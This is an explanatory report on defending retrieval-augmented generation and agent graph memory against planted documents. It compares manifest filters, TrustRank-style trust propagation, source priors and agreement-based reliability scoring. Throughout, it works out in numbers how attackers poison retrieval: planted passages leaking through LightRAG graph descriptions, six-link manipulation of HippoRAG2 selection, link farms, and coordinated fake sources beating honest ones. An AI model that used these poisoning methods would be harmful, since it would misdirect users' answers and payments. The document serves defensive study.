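The full defense stopped every attack, but it refused four out of five poisoned questions and most of the clean ones. The answer check never found a contradiction in this batch. It only failed to confirm sentences, partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A well-built answer check might do much better. The graph check had no measurable effect because its table covered only about half the questions and the planted relations didn't contradict any number in it.

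The manifest filter provided nearly all the benefit without judging whether any text was true. Rewriting a document can't add it to the manifest. In one run against a tailored attack's control set, the prompts contained 2,876 passages, none of them from the 360 planted documents.

The filter also caused no measurable loss on clean questions in the configuration used, partly because every official passage got the same trust bonus, so their order hardly changed. In a separate test on an unpoisoned index, accuracy didn't change, but the uncertainty range came within 0.36 points of the author's limit on loss. A variant that looked for unusual passages by a different route through the graph lost 32 points.

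### The poison that got past the manifest

In the few attacks that succeeded with the manifest filter on, none of the answers cited a planted passage. The author captured the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions but not in the retrieved passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions while indexing the planted documents, merging text from several sources without recording which documents it came from, so the filter had no source to check.

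A test with a legitimate document exposed the same gap. The author indexed a 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with the amendment indexed and registered in the manifest. The author then removed the amendment from the manifest. A filter that blocks unregistered documents should have brought the score back to about 3, but the system answered 17 correctly.

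The filter kept the amendment's passages out of every prompt that the author captured. But for 14 of the 16 questions on which the author could trace the amendment's wording, it came in through the graph descriptions instead. This leak let the poison through, and it also made the filter appear harmless to new official documents. If the leak were closed, an official amendment would be missing from the answers until someone registered it.

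The thesis recommends checking the manifest before indexing, so that an unapproved document never reaches the graph, and recording the provenance of each description in the graph. Amendments would enter through an authenticated channel, and answers would name the edition and its effective date. The system had trouble with editions even without an attacker. In all three indexes, it gave wrong answers to both test questions about which official document a value belonged to. The thesis didn't test the defenses on the larger collections, where a manifest would be harder to maintain than one listing two files.

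### Trusted records, chosen by someone else

A graph can also mislead an assistant even when every record it returns is genuine. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that several people or agents write to. These systems store records, link them through the people and things they mention, and use the links to choose which records an agent reads. A writer who adds links can therefore change which records the agent reads without adding a record that the agent sees.

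In one example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares its memory adds six links that move an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results. The first agent reads only trusted records but still pays the wrong author.

One of the systems they attacked, HippoRAG2, scores records with a random walk. The walk starts at the entities named in the question, follows links, and returns to the start with probability ½ at each step. Records that the walk visits often get high scores, and the top five go to the model. A new link from a starting entity takes a share of the visits that used to go to its other neighbors:

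score moved ≈ ½ × the sum, over the starting entities, of (entity's score × W ÷ (W + weight of its existing links))

W is the weight of the new link, and the ½ is the chance that the walk continues. The attack works if the score moved exceeds the gap between the attacker's chosen record and the last record selected. In one of the paper's cases, four starting entities had scores of about 0.001 and link weights of 3, and a fifth had a score of 0.012 and a link weight of 20. Adding one link of weight 1 from each moved ½ × (4 × 0.001 ÷ 4 + 0.012 ÷ 21), or about 0.00079. This exceeded the gap of 0.00076, so the wrong record entered the top five.

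Six links of weight 1 or less changed the selection for 32% to 50% of questions, depending on the graph. Far fewer of these changes led to harm. In a test with simulated payments, the attack misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent made correctly without it. The worst result came from Graphiti, another memory system, when it ranked facts by how often people had mentioned them. An attacker resubmitted facts that the victim had already stored, and 70% of 66 previously correct answers became wrong. Those 66 came from questions on which a few resubmissions could work, so the 70% rate doesn't apply to all questions.

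A check on each record's writer passes every record in these attacks, and it is right to. FIDES has the same limit, since it tracks text that flows into a result but not the influence that decides which text gets picked. Fei and colleagues propose counting a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records. They compared this rule with other defenses on long two-person conversations, in which each speaker was in turn the victim and the attacker:

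| Defense | Needed records found, no attack | Questions with a correct record selected, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Drop selected records within two steps of a suspect link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Count links only at their writer's own records | 39.6% | 58.6% |

The third defense did worse than no defense because the attacker attached the suspect links to entities mentioned in the victim's own records, and the defense then discarded those records. The second defense, the strict write control from the start of this section, failed here because more than half the questions needed something the other speaker had said. Questions in shared workspaces often depend on what other people have said too.

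The rule requires the memory to record who wrote each link, and it doesn't address false content. LightRAG's local search wasn't vulnerable to this attack in Fei and colleagues' tests, although poisoned descriptions got into its prompts in He's tests. An attacker who knows the rule can still attach many records to the entities in a question and crowd out their other links. Fei and colleagues calculate that this could push out the correct record for at most 9.7% of questions in their conversation data. The limit applies to each writer separately, so one person with many accounts could do more. Fei and colleagues suggest combining the rule with identities that are hard to create in bulk.

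## What did search engines learn from scoring trust through links?

Since the late 1990s, search engines have ranked web pages with a walk along links much like the one in HippoRAG2, the memory system that Fei and colleagues attacked. People have planted links to manipulate the rankings for almost as long, so search companies and researchers have spent more than twenty years working out how much trust one page should pass to another.

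### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, the method on which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google, scores a page by the links that point to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more. The score of page p is

r(p) = a × the sum, over pages q that link to p, of (r(q) ÷ number of links on q) + (1 − a) ÷ N

N is the number of pages on the web, and a is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, split evenly among its links. The last term gives every page the same small amount, even if no other page links to it.

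A link farm collects those small amounts. It is a set of pages that somebody creates to link to a page they want to promote. Suppose page X exchanges links with k farm pages, and no other page links to any of them. Solving the equation gives X a score of (1 + 0.85k) ÷ (1.85N). With 1,000 farm pages, that is about 3,000 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Software can produce farm pages by the thousand, so X's score depends mostly on how many its owner makes.

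Links from other people's pages are worth more to spammers than links from their own, and spammers can get them without permission in several ways. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, describes spammers who post links in blog comments, wikis and message boards. Others buy an expired domain that honest sites still link to and inherit its score. Others build a honey pot, which is a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the spam. Honest authors link to the manuals, and the hidden links pass the resulting score to the spam.

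Some campaigns to influence search results used only real sites. Search engines also treat the words of a link as a description of the page it leads to. By 2006, Google returned pages about George W. Bush and Michael Moore for the search "miserable failure" because enough people had linked to those pages with those words.

### TrustRank starts from pages that a person has checked

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed the term that link farms exploit. Their equation is

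t = a T t + (1 − a) d

Here t is the list of all trust scores, and T is the table that splits each page's score evenly among the pages it links to. The list d gives equal shares, adding up to 1, to a small set of vetted pages called seeds, and 0 to every other page. PageRank uses the same equation, but its d gives an equal share to every page on the web. In TrustRank, a page scores 0 if no chain of links leads from a seed to it, no matter how large its link farm is.

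The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Spam pages often link to good pages, but those links earn the spam pages no trust.

Trust decreases with distance from the seed pages in two ways. The factor a removes 15% at every step, because a page three links from a seed is less certain to be good than a page one link away. Each page also splits its trust among its links, on the theory that people choose each link less carefully when a page has hundreds. A seed with two links passes half of its remaining trust to each target, and a seed with three passes a third.

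Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their seeds from the index of AltaVista, a search engine of the time. The index held several billion pages in August 2003, which the team grouped into 31 million sites. They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ranked the sites by inverse PageRank, which is PageRank with every link reversed. A site scores well if many others can be reached from it, so its trust will travel far.
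2. They took the top 25,000 and found a heavy share of spam among the highest-ranked, because spammers had copied a large public web directory, links included. The team dropped every site that none of the major directories listed, which left about 7,900.
3. They reviewed the top 1,250 of those by hand.
4. They kept only sites with an identifiable organization in control of the content, such as a government body, a university or a company. This left 178 seeds, or one for every 174,000 sites.

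Spammers had reached the top of the candidate list in step 2 before TrustRank existed, so an allowlist drafted automatically, for example from the domains that a search engine returns most often, may also contain spam. The rule in step 4 was meant to make the list last, since a site backed by a real institution is less likely to become untrustworthy within a few years.

To test the scores, the team split the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi judged all 1,000 after watching search-company staff do the same work. Of the 748 sites he could use, 135 were spam.

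TrustRank worked well at the top of the ranking. Its first five groups of sites, cut to the same sizes as PageRank's, contained almost no spam, while nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second group were spam. TrustRank moved those spam sites down by seven groups on average. It was much less effective as a filter, because keeping only the first ten groups would have raised the share of good sites from 82% to 86% while removing 45% of the good ones. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of 0, which didn't separate the good sites from the bad.

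The team left out 252 sites, including 22 that hosted personal pages. These 22 had too many writers for Gyöngyi to call a whole site good or bad, though he notes that judging single pages would have avoided the problem. The test therefore provides little evidence about the kind of shared site where outsiders now plant text for AI systems.

The choice of seeds also favors some subjects over others. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison point out that a seed set may not cover every topic on the web and that TrustRank favors larger communities. They propose dividing the seeds by topic and calculating a separate trust score for each topic. The same idea applies to an allowlist for a language model, since a health agency is a good source on drug doses but not on tax.

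### What one comment does to the scores

In a small web scored by TrustRank, seed S links to page A, and A links to page B. B has no outgoing links, so it passes no trust on. Spam page X exchanges links with three farm pages, and no other page links to X. With a decay factor of a = 0.85, S scores 0.15, A scores 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and B scores 0.85 × 0.1275 = 0.108. X and its farm pages score 0.

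Then somebody posts a comment on A with a link to X. A now has two links, so B and X each receive 0.85 × 0.1275 ÷ 2 = 0.0542. X passes 85% of its score to the farm pages, and they pass back 85% of that, so 72.25% of X's trust returns to it:

X = 0.0542 + 0.7225 X, which gives X = 0.0542 ÷ 0.2775 = 0.195

| Page | Trust before the comment | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| S (seed) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
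| A | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| B | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| X (spam) | 0 | 0.195 |
| Each farm page | 0 | 0.055 |

The spam page now outranks the human-vetted seed, and each farm page narrowly outranks B. Without the farm, X would have scored 0.054. The farm creates no trust, but it keeps sending the same leaked trust back to X, which multiplies X's score by 3.6.

Gyöngyi and colleagues knew about this weakness and gave unmoderated message boards as an example of how a good page ends up linking to a bad one. In their sample web of seven pages, a spam page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, and one of the good pages scored 0.12.

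Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, list TrustRank among the reputation models and call such models vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. In the example, every extra farm page raises X's score under PageRank. Under TrustRank, X scores 0.195 with one farm page or a thousand, because the farm can only circulate the leaked trust. Adding more fake pages therefore doesn't help a spammer, but adding fake accounts still does, since each can place a link on another real page.

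Splitting a page's score among its links limits how much each link can pass on. If A had 100 links instead of 2, the link in the comment would have given X a score of only 0.004. An attacker therefore gains little from a long discussion thread unless they have posted most of its links.

### Distrust and marked links

Distrust can also spread backwards through links. If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to known spam is suspect. Anti-Trust Rank, which Krishnan and Raj proposed in 2006, runs the TrustRank calculation on reversed links, starting from pages that reviewers have identified as spam.

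Suppose reviewers have identified X in the small web above. Four pages link to X, so each receives a quarter of the distrust that X passes on. X gets a distrust score of 0.327, and each farm page gets 0.070. Page A, whose only problem is an open comment section, also gets 0.070, and the seed gets 0.059 because it links to A.

So distrust alone can't distinguish a page that a spammer owns from one where a spammer has posted links. It also lets attackers hurt a competitor by posting links to known spam on the competitor's pages. Subtracting distrust from trust works better in this example, where A keeps a positive score of 0.058 while X and its farm pages fall below zero. But it requires a reviewer to have found X, so distrust always lags behind a spammer who keeps making new sites.

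The simpler remedy is to mark the link. In 2005 the main search engines agreed on a tag called nofollow, which a site can add to a link to show that it doesn't vouch for the target. Wikipedia and much blog and forum software add it automatically to links that users post. If A's software had done so and the search engine had ignored marked links, X would have stayed at 0. Google (2024) also recommends the tag for links from an old site to a new one when the owner has moved content that broke Google's rules.

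Nofollow works because the site's software applies it to every link users post, without evaluating the link. Commenters can't remove it. It is an origin label in the sense used here, and it applies to individual links, a finer level of labeling than most retrieval systems provide.

However, nofollow marks only links and removes only the score that a link would pass on. The comment stays on the page. The recommendations that Zhang and colleagues planted didn't need to pass a score to any other page, so nofollow wouldn't have affected them. Since 2019 Google has also accepted a separate tag for links in user-generated content. That tag doesn't cover the text around a link, but an equivalent for text would let a retrieval system identify which sentences on a page came from users.

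### Renting out a good name

A spammer can also pay for a place on a trusted site. A newspaper's reputation raises the ranking of every page on its domain, so companies pay publishers to host coupon pages or product reviews that would rank poorly anywhere else. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and the SEO industry calls it parasite SEO.

Google announced a policy against it in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May. In November, Google reworded the policy to cover "publishing third-party pages on a site in an attempt to abuse search rankings" by using the host's ranking signals. Publishers had argued that they supervised the content or partly owned the business behind it, but Google decided that pages made by a third party remained third-party content however involved the host was. At the end of 2024, enforcement still depended entirely on manual actions, which are penalties that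 Google's staff impose on a site, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search.

Google's site reputation abuse policy allows third-party content, including work by a site's own users and freelancers, unless it is published there to exploit the site's reputation. Reviewers therefore have to judge why the content was published, and Google says it doesn't simply accept a site's own account of how it was produced. Moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't resolve a violation. Moving them to another well-known site may create the same problem there, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is usually fine.

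Google also has a separate system that looks for sections of a site that are independent of the main content or very different from it, and scores them as if they were standalone sites. A coupon section is then ranked on its own merits. Google stresses that a section that loses traffic this way hasn't broken any rule. A retrieval system that gives trust scores to domains could copy this approach, for example by scoring a newspaper's news pages and partner pages separately.

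Publishers objected to the policy. Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The Commission said the policy affected a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Breaching the act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

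To avert an antitrust fine, Google stopped applying manual demotions under this policy to users in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein on August 30, 2026, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The policy remains in force elsewhere. An AI system that takes its pages from Google may therefore receive rented pages for a user in Paris that it wouldn't receive for one in New York. Reuters mentions only manual demotions, so the separate scoring of site sections presumably continues everywhere.

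These measures would mostly miss a planted comment on an old Reddit thread. The comment has the purpose that the policy forbids, but the policy covers third-party pages, and the thread existed before the attacker commented. Scoring the section separately wouldn't help either, because the thread's ranking is legitimate.

### Scoring a site by its facts

TrustRank is designed to detect spam, but a site without spam can still be wrong. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, scores sites by how many of their facts are correct, without using links.

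Sixteen extraction programs read more than 2 billion pages and produced 2.8 billion statements, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". To score a page, the method has to know which statements are true, and to know that, it needs to know which pages are reliable. It starts with a guess and repeats four steps:

1. It estimates whether each statement is really on the page or whether an extraction program misread the page.
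2. It estimates the true value of each property, giving reliable pages more weight.
3. It sets each page's score to the average probability that its statements are true.
4. It updates the error rates of the extraction programs.

In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. If every page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. The USA gets 15⁴ = 50,625 and Kenya gets 15² = 225, so the method gives the USA a probability of 99.5%.

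The multiplication is valid only if the pages make their mistakes independently. If someone sets up three more pages that repeat "Kenya", its odds rise to 15⁵ = 759,375, and the formula gives this wrong answer a 94% probability. A better reputation offers little protection, because a page that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 90, and two mediocre pages outweigh it (15 × 15 = 225). Later rounds would lower the score of pages that keep getting other facts wrong, but pages that copy correct facts from elsewhere and falsify only one would presumably still score well. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some sites copy from others and that methods for detecting this needed more work before they could run on billions of sources.

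Step 1 matters because the programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the paper's example, five programs read eight pages. Counting every reading as a vote gives a 12 to 12 tie between the USA and Kenya, although only two pages say Kenya. An operator who uses a language model to check sources for accuracy also risks blaming a source for the model's misreading.

The team scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites from which they believed they had correctly extracted at least five statements. They compared the scores with PageRank on 2,000 random sites and found the two "almost orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of all sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by factual accuracy. Forums often scored low too. One Yahoo Answers user wrote that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, came from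 New Zealand.

The team also drew 100 sites at random from those with accuracy scores above 0.9 and checked ten statements from each. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 had too few facts worth knowing. On a site about Hindi films, for example, most of the statements were that the films were in Hindi. The paper proposes the score as an additional signal and doesn't report testing it in live search results.

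A page often has too few facts to judge. About 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five statements. The researchers therefore began with the smallest unit, one kind of fact on one page, and merged it with others only when it had too little data. If a site has two statements each about birth dates, birthplaces and gender, each group is too small alone, but the combined six are enough to score the site. An operator could treat forum accounts the same way, scoring an account on its own record once it has one and using the forum's average until then.

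The method can only score the accuracy of statements that can be checked against a database. A database has no entry to compare with "The best brunch in Detroit is at this restaurant", so an accuracy score wouldn't have affected the businesses that Zhang and colleagues invented.

### Which lessons carry over to language models

People who search the web choose which results to open, so moving a spam site from the first page of results to the tenth is nearly as good as deleting it. A RAG system puts every retrieved passage into the prompt, and the removal tests on PoisonedRAG found that one planted passage was usually enough for the attack to succeed. On a popular subject, a low trust score will keep a bad page out because many better pages rank above it. On an obscure one, the bad page may be among the only ten that match, and the system will retrieve it despite its low score. A RAG system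 therefore also needs a minimum trust score, below which it discards pages.

The hand-picked seed set carries over well to a company assistant. The assistant needs to cover far fewer sources than AltaVista did, so the company's staff could vet a large share of them directly and guess less about the rest. The requirement that an identifiable organization be in control also carries over, and it is easier to check for a department than for a website.

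Most private collections, such as emails, contracts and support tickets, have no links between documents, so TrustRank would give every document outside the seed set a score of 0. Other relationships can replace links if they are hard enough to forge. A signed contract that refers to a price list by version number is good evidence for that version, and so is an approval that the document system records. A reply to an email isn't, because people reply to strangers, and a link in an outsider's email is no better evidence than the comment on page A. Some researchers connect retrieved documents that agree and spread trust along these artificial links.

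When a system builds its own links, as memory graphs do, the operator must decide who may create them. Fei and colleagues' rule, which counts a writer's links only on that writer's own records, works much like nofollow. Both stop someone from passing on trust that belongs to another party's page or record, and require the system to know who placed each link.

Fact scoring faces a different shortage, of documents that state the same fact. Dong and colleagues could estimate the truth because many websites repeat the same facts. In a company, the current refund limit may appear in only one policy document, and a supplier's bank account in only one contract. One planted document that contradicts the real one then ties the count, and two outnumber it. The operator would have to say in advance which document has authority over which fact.

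## How can a trust score be combined with relevance in ranking?

Once a source has a trust score, the system still has to weigh that score against how well each passage matches the question. The simplest rule multiplies the two:

score = similarity × source prior

Similarity measures how close the passage's vector is to the question's, with a maximum of 1. The source prior is a number the operator assigns to a source before looking at the passage.

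Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this rule on 120 health documents and ten questions. They set the priors by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organizations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each question, the system took the 15 closest documents, applied the priors and kept the best five.

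Precision@5, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevant here means on the right topic, not accurate. Ten of the documents were false medical claims that the researchers had written to match the questions. The rule did much less against those, which went from filling 16 of the 50 top-five places to filling 14. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. All ten questions still had at least one planted document in the top five, and one is often enough for an attack to succeed.

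The test also favored the defense, because every planted document had an accurate label as AI-generated or user-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon note that an attacker who obtained a high-trust label would escape the penalty, and planted documents with false labels were harder to suppress in their tests. They call the results exploratory, since ten questions are too few for a significance test.

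### The similarity an attacker needs

Suppose a trusted passage has similarity s_t and its source has prior_t. An attacker's passage draws level when the two products are equal:

s_a × prior_a = s_t × prior_t, so s_a = s_t × (prior_t ÷ prior_a)

If the trusted passage has a similarity of 0.70 and a prior of 1.0, an attacker whose source has a prior of 0.8 needs a similarity of 0.875 to match its score. With a prior of 0.7, the attacker needs a perfect 1.0. Below 0.7, the attacker can't match the trusted passage at all, even though such a prior may look mild.

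Other systems add the two numbers. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity. The attacker then needs s_a = s_t + 1.5 × (trust_t − trust_a), which is a stricter requirement at these values:

| Trust in the attacker's source | Similarity needed, product | Similarity needed, sum |
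|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | impossible |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

The sum can also favor trusted passages that have little to do with the question. A passage with trust 0.9 and similarity 0.1 scores 0.58, which beats a passage with trust 0.3 and similarity 0.9 at 0.54. Under the product rule, the second passage scores higher, at 0.27 to 0.09. Li and Chen saw accuracy fall slightly when they gave trust too much weight, because trusted but less relevant documents took up places in the results.

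Like a low TrustRank score, a ban of this kind can fail on obscure subjects, because the attacker only has to outscore the lowest-ranked passage that gets in. A planted forum post with a prior of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32, while a genuine page from an unknown source with a prior of 0.35 and a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.30. A similar effect may explain why the weights made results worse on two health questions, which the researchers attribute to reweighting that pushed out genuine documents with low priors.

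High similarity is also easy for an attacker to achieve. Korn's planted passages were retrieved almost every time once they repeated the question. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026) note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*.

In the first row of the table, the planted text sits on a trusted source. The priors cancel, so the attacker only has to match the genuine passage's similarity. A weight can even help the attacker. If the correct information is on a specialist's blog (prior 0.50, similarity 0.70) and the false version is on a page that a company has rented from a newspaper (prior 0.75), the false version needs a similarity of only 0.47 to outrank it.

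### Trust earned by agreement

Hand-set priors are guesses about whole categories of source. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a score for each source from how often it agrees with the others. Their method, RA-RAG, works in five steps:

1. The system writes fact-checking questions based on the documents.
2. A model answers each question from one source at a time. A separate check changes any answer that the source's documents don't support to "I don't know".
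3. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote. At first, every source has a weight of 1.
4. Each source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". Its new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable, skips any that have nothing relevant, and takes a vote among the first four that remain. With 1,000 sources, this method was 76.8% accurate, compared with 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance.

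Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on nine simulated sources, each covering 60% of the questions. Good sources gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. With four bad sources, RA-RAG answered 69.6% of one dataset's questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for an equal vote and 45.8% for standard RAG. With seven bad sources, RA-RAG's accuracy fell to 55.8%, the equal vote's to 32.7% and standard RAG's to 29.4%.

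Two good sources could outvote seven bad ones because the bad ones rarely agreed. The researchers had each bad source choose its wrong answer at random from nine possibilities, independently of the others. The two good sources agreed with each other and therefore looked reliable. An attacker who controlled all seven bad sources would make them all give the same wrong answer.

The method did well on real material that nobody had coordinated. It estimated the share of true statements by two politicians and an account on X by checking them against Google News. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% from fact-checkers or manual checks. The authors warn that specialized subjects offer fewer sources to compare, and that a reliable account can suddenly spread false information if it is hacked.

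### Fake sources with perfect records

Coordinated fake sites can earn higher weights than honest ones. In an invented example, five honest sites each answer 8 of 10 fact-checking questions correctly, and their mistakes fall on different questions. An attacker sets up fake sites that copy accurate pages on every subject except one, where they all give the same false answer. The fact-checking questions don't cover that subject. The vote on each question picks the correct answer, so the honest sites earn a reliability of 0.8 and the fake sites earn 1.0.

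A user then asks about the attacker's subject, and all five honest sites answer correctly. The votes are as follows:

| Fake sites | Weight of each fake | Weight of each honest site | All sites vote, false to true | Top four vote, false to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 11.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.6 | 12 to 23 | 12 to 9.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 21 to 27 | 21 to 5.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.2 | 32 to 31 | 32 to 0 |

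Four fake sites beat five honest ones when every site votes. If only the four sites rated most reliable vote, two fakes are enough, because their perfect records put them at the top, and four fakes shut out the honest sites entirely.

If fake sites outnumber honest ones from the start, they don't need accurate content, because their false answers win the first round, when all weights are equal. If the honest sites never match a winning answer, their reliability falls to 0 and their weight to −1, so their support for a true answer counts against it.

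This is a Sybil attack on learned trust, and the weakness predates RAG. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied it in crowdsourcing, where software combines workers' answers and gives more weight to workers it estimates to be reliable.

Close agreement can also be a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that coordinated planted documents tend to sit closer together in the embedding space than honest evidence does. It uses this to defend against them after retrieval, and reports much lower attack success on three datasets. So the same agreement that raises a source's weight in RA-RAG makes a document suspect here. Whether agreement should count for or against a document depends on whether the documents are independent, which can't be determined from the text alone. Twenty newspapers that print the same agency report will also sit close together, and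 an attacker can have a language model write each fake differently.

Fake passages can do damage without taking every place in the ranking. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026), which searches 21 million Wikipedia passages, planted passages took an average of 4 of the top 10 places with one ranking method and 3.75 with another. The researchers added the planted passages to the candidates before the final ranking, so these figures don't reflect how hard it is for a fake to become a candidate.

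A better defense is to make identities hard to obtain. Kumar and Sahaym attach trust to an authenticated identity and say that their system's resistance to Sybil attacks is "inherited, not provided", meaning it is only as good as the service that issues the identities. A company can use its staff directory as that service. On the open web, the nearest equivalent is domain registration, which costs a few dollars.

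### Trust from users' feedback

Users can supply some of the judgment that agreement lacks. Li and Chen start from ratings of a few documents and spread them through a graph. Two documents get a supporting link if they come from the same source or if a language-inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, finds that they agree. They get a contradicting link if it finds that they conflict. The system then chooses trust scores between 0 and 1 that make this sum as small as possible:

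sum over supporting links of w × (trust_i − trust_j)² + sum over contradicting links of w × (trust_i + trust_j − 1)² + sum over rated documents of (trust − rating)²

Here w is the confidence in the link, and a rating is 0.9 for reliable or 0.1 for unreliable. The first part favours similar scores for documents that support each other, and the second favours opposite scores for documents that conflict. Suppose a user rates document A as reliable, B comes from the same website as A, and C contradicts B. The sum falls to zero when A and B score 0.9 and C scores 0.1, so the user's one rating determines the scores of all three documents.

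That is efficient if B is genuine. If B is a planted post on A's website, B inherits A's score and the page that corrects B gets 0.1. Same-source links therefore give the graph the same weakness as a domain-wide prior.

The experiments used 300 questions from each of three datasets, half of them with planted documents that contradicted the right answer. The researchers simulated ratings for 30% of the documents. The genuine share of the top five rose from between 38% and 57% to between 77% and 96%, depending on the dataset and search method. Tests with parts of the system removed, on one dataset and one model, show where the gain came from:

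| Version | Correct answers | Genuine documents in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 28% | 54% |
| Trust instruction in the prompt, without optimized scores | 27% | 54% |
| Optimized scores in the prompt only | 35% | 54% |
| Optimized scores in the ranking only | 41% | 87% |
| Optimized scores in both | 46% | 88% |

Changing the ranking helped about twice as much as telling the model the scores. A second set of tests, with a different model and two datasets, separated the effect of the ratings from the effect of spreading them through the graph. Ranking by similarity alone gave 31% correct answers. Dropping documents rated unreliable and boosting those rated reliable, without using the graph, gave 36%. Spreading the ratings through links found in the text gave 44%, and adding the same-source links gave 49%.

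The last step is the least convincing. Two of the datasets don't record sources, so Li and Chen invented them, putting genuine and planted documents in separate groups. Links within a group therefore never joined a genuine document to a planted one, though links within a real website could. Kumar and Sahaym's simulated sources also separated planted from genuine documents perfectly, and they say their trust figures are therefore not evidence of detection. Li and Chen's 44% without source links is a fairer guide, and still a clear improvement. Their method also did best on 100 questions whose web pages conflicted naturally, with 59% correct against 48% for similarity alone and 56% for the strongest rival.

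Even when 40% of the ratings were wrong at random, the system beat the version without ratings. But an attacker's ratings wouldn't be random, because one person could use many accounts to approve the same planted document. Real users also rate answers rather than documents, so the system has to work out which document each answer came from. And users can only correct errors they notice, so Dana, who pays suppliers, might well approve an answer that gives the attacker's bank account.

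### Mutual support without an anchor

ClaimTrust, which Qian, Li and Wang (2025) describe in *ClaimTrust*, spreads trust without users' feedback. A language model extracts factual claims from each document and decides which claims support or contradict each other. Documents chosen as trusted start with a score of 1.0 and all others with 0.5. The system then updates every score until the changes are negligible:

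new score = 0.15 × starting score + 0.85 × (support − contradiction + 1) ÷ 2

Support is the average score of the documents that back this one, and contradiction is the average score of those that dispute it.

Qian and colleagues tested ClaimTrust on 814 political news articles and 200 questions. The expected answer appeared in 1.5% of responses both with and without ClaimTrust. The average grade that a language model gave the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.365 to 0.406 with ClaimTrust. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the first measure was so low that it could hardly show a difference, and a higher grade from a model doesn't prove that an answer is more accurate.

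A more basic problem is that the formula rewards agreement whether the claims are true or invented. If two documents start at 0.5, support each other and face no contradiction, their score x must satisfy x = 0.075 + 0.425 × (x + 1), which gives 0.8696. Several documents in the paper's sample output have exactly this score. A truthful document that no other document repeats stays at 0.5.

If two fake documents support each other and a truthful document contradicts both, and they contradict it, the fakes settle at a trust score of 0.73 and the truthful document at 0.19. ClaimTrust gives every new document a score of 0.5, and mutual support increases it. Under TrustRank, two fakes that no other document links to would have no trust to pass to each other.

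### What to do with a source nobody knows

A trust score of 0.5 can mean that a source has been right in 500 cases out of 1,000, or that nobody has checked it. Kumar and Sahaym distinguish these cases with a Beta distribution, which starts from a neutral estimate and changes as evidence accumulates. In a common version, the estimate is (right + 1) ÷ (checked + 2). A new source gets 0.5, one that was right 3 times out of 3 gets 0.8, and one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.89, so a short perfect record counts for less than a long good one. This would also have reduced the fake sites' lead in the example.

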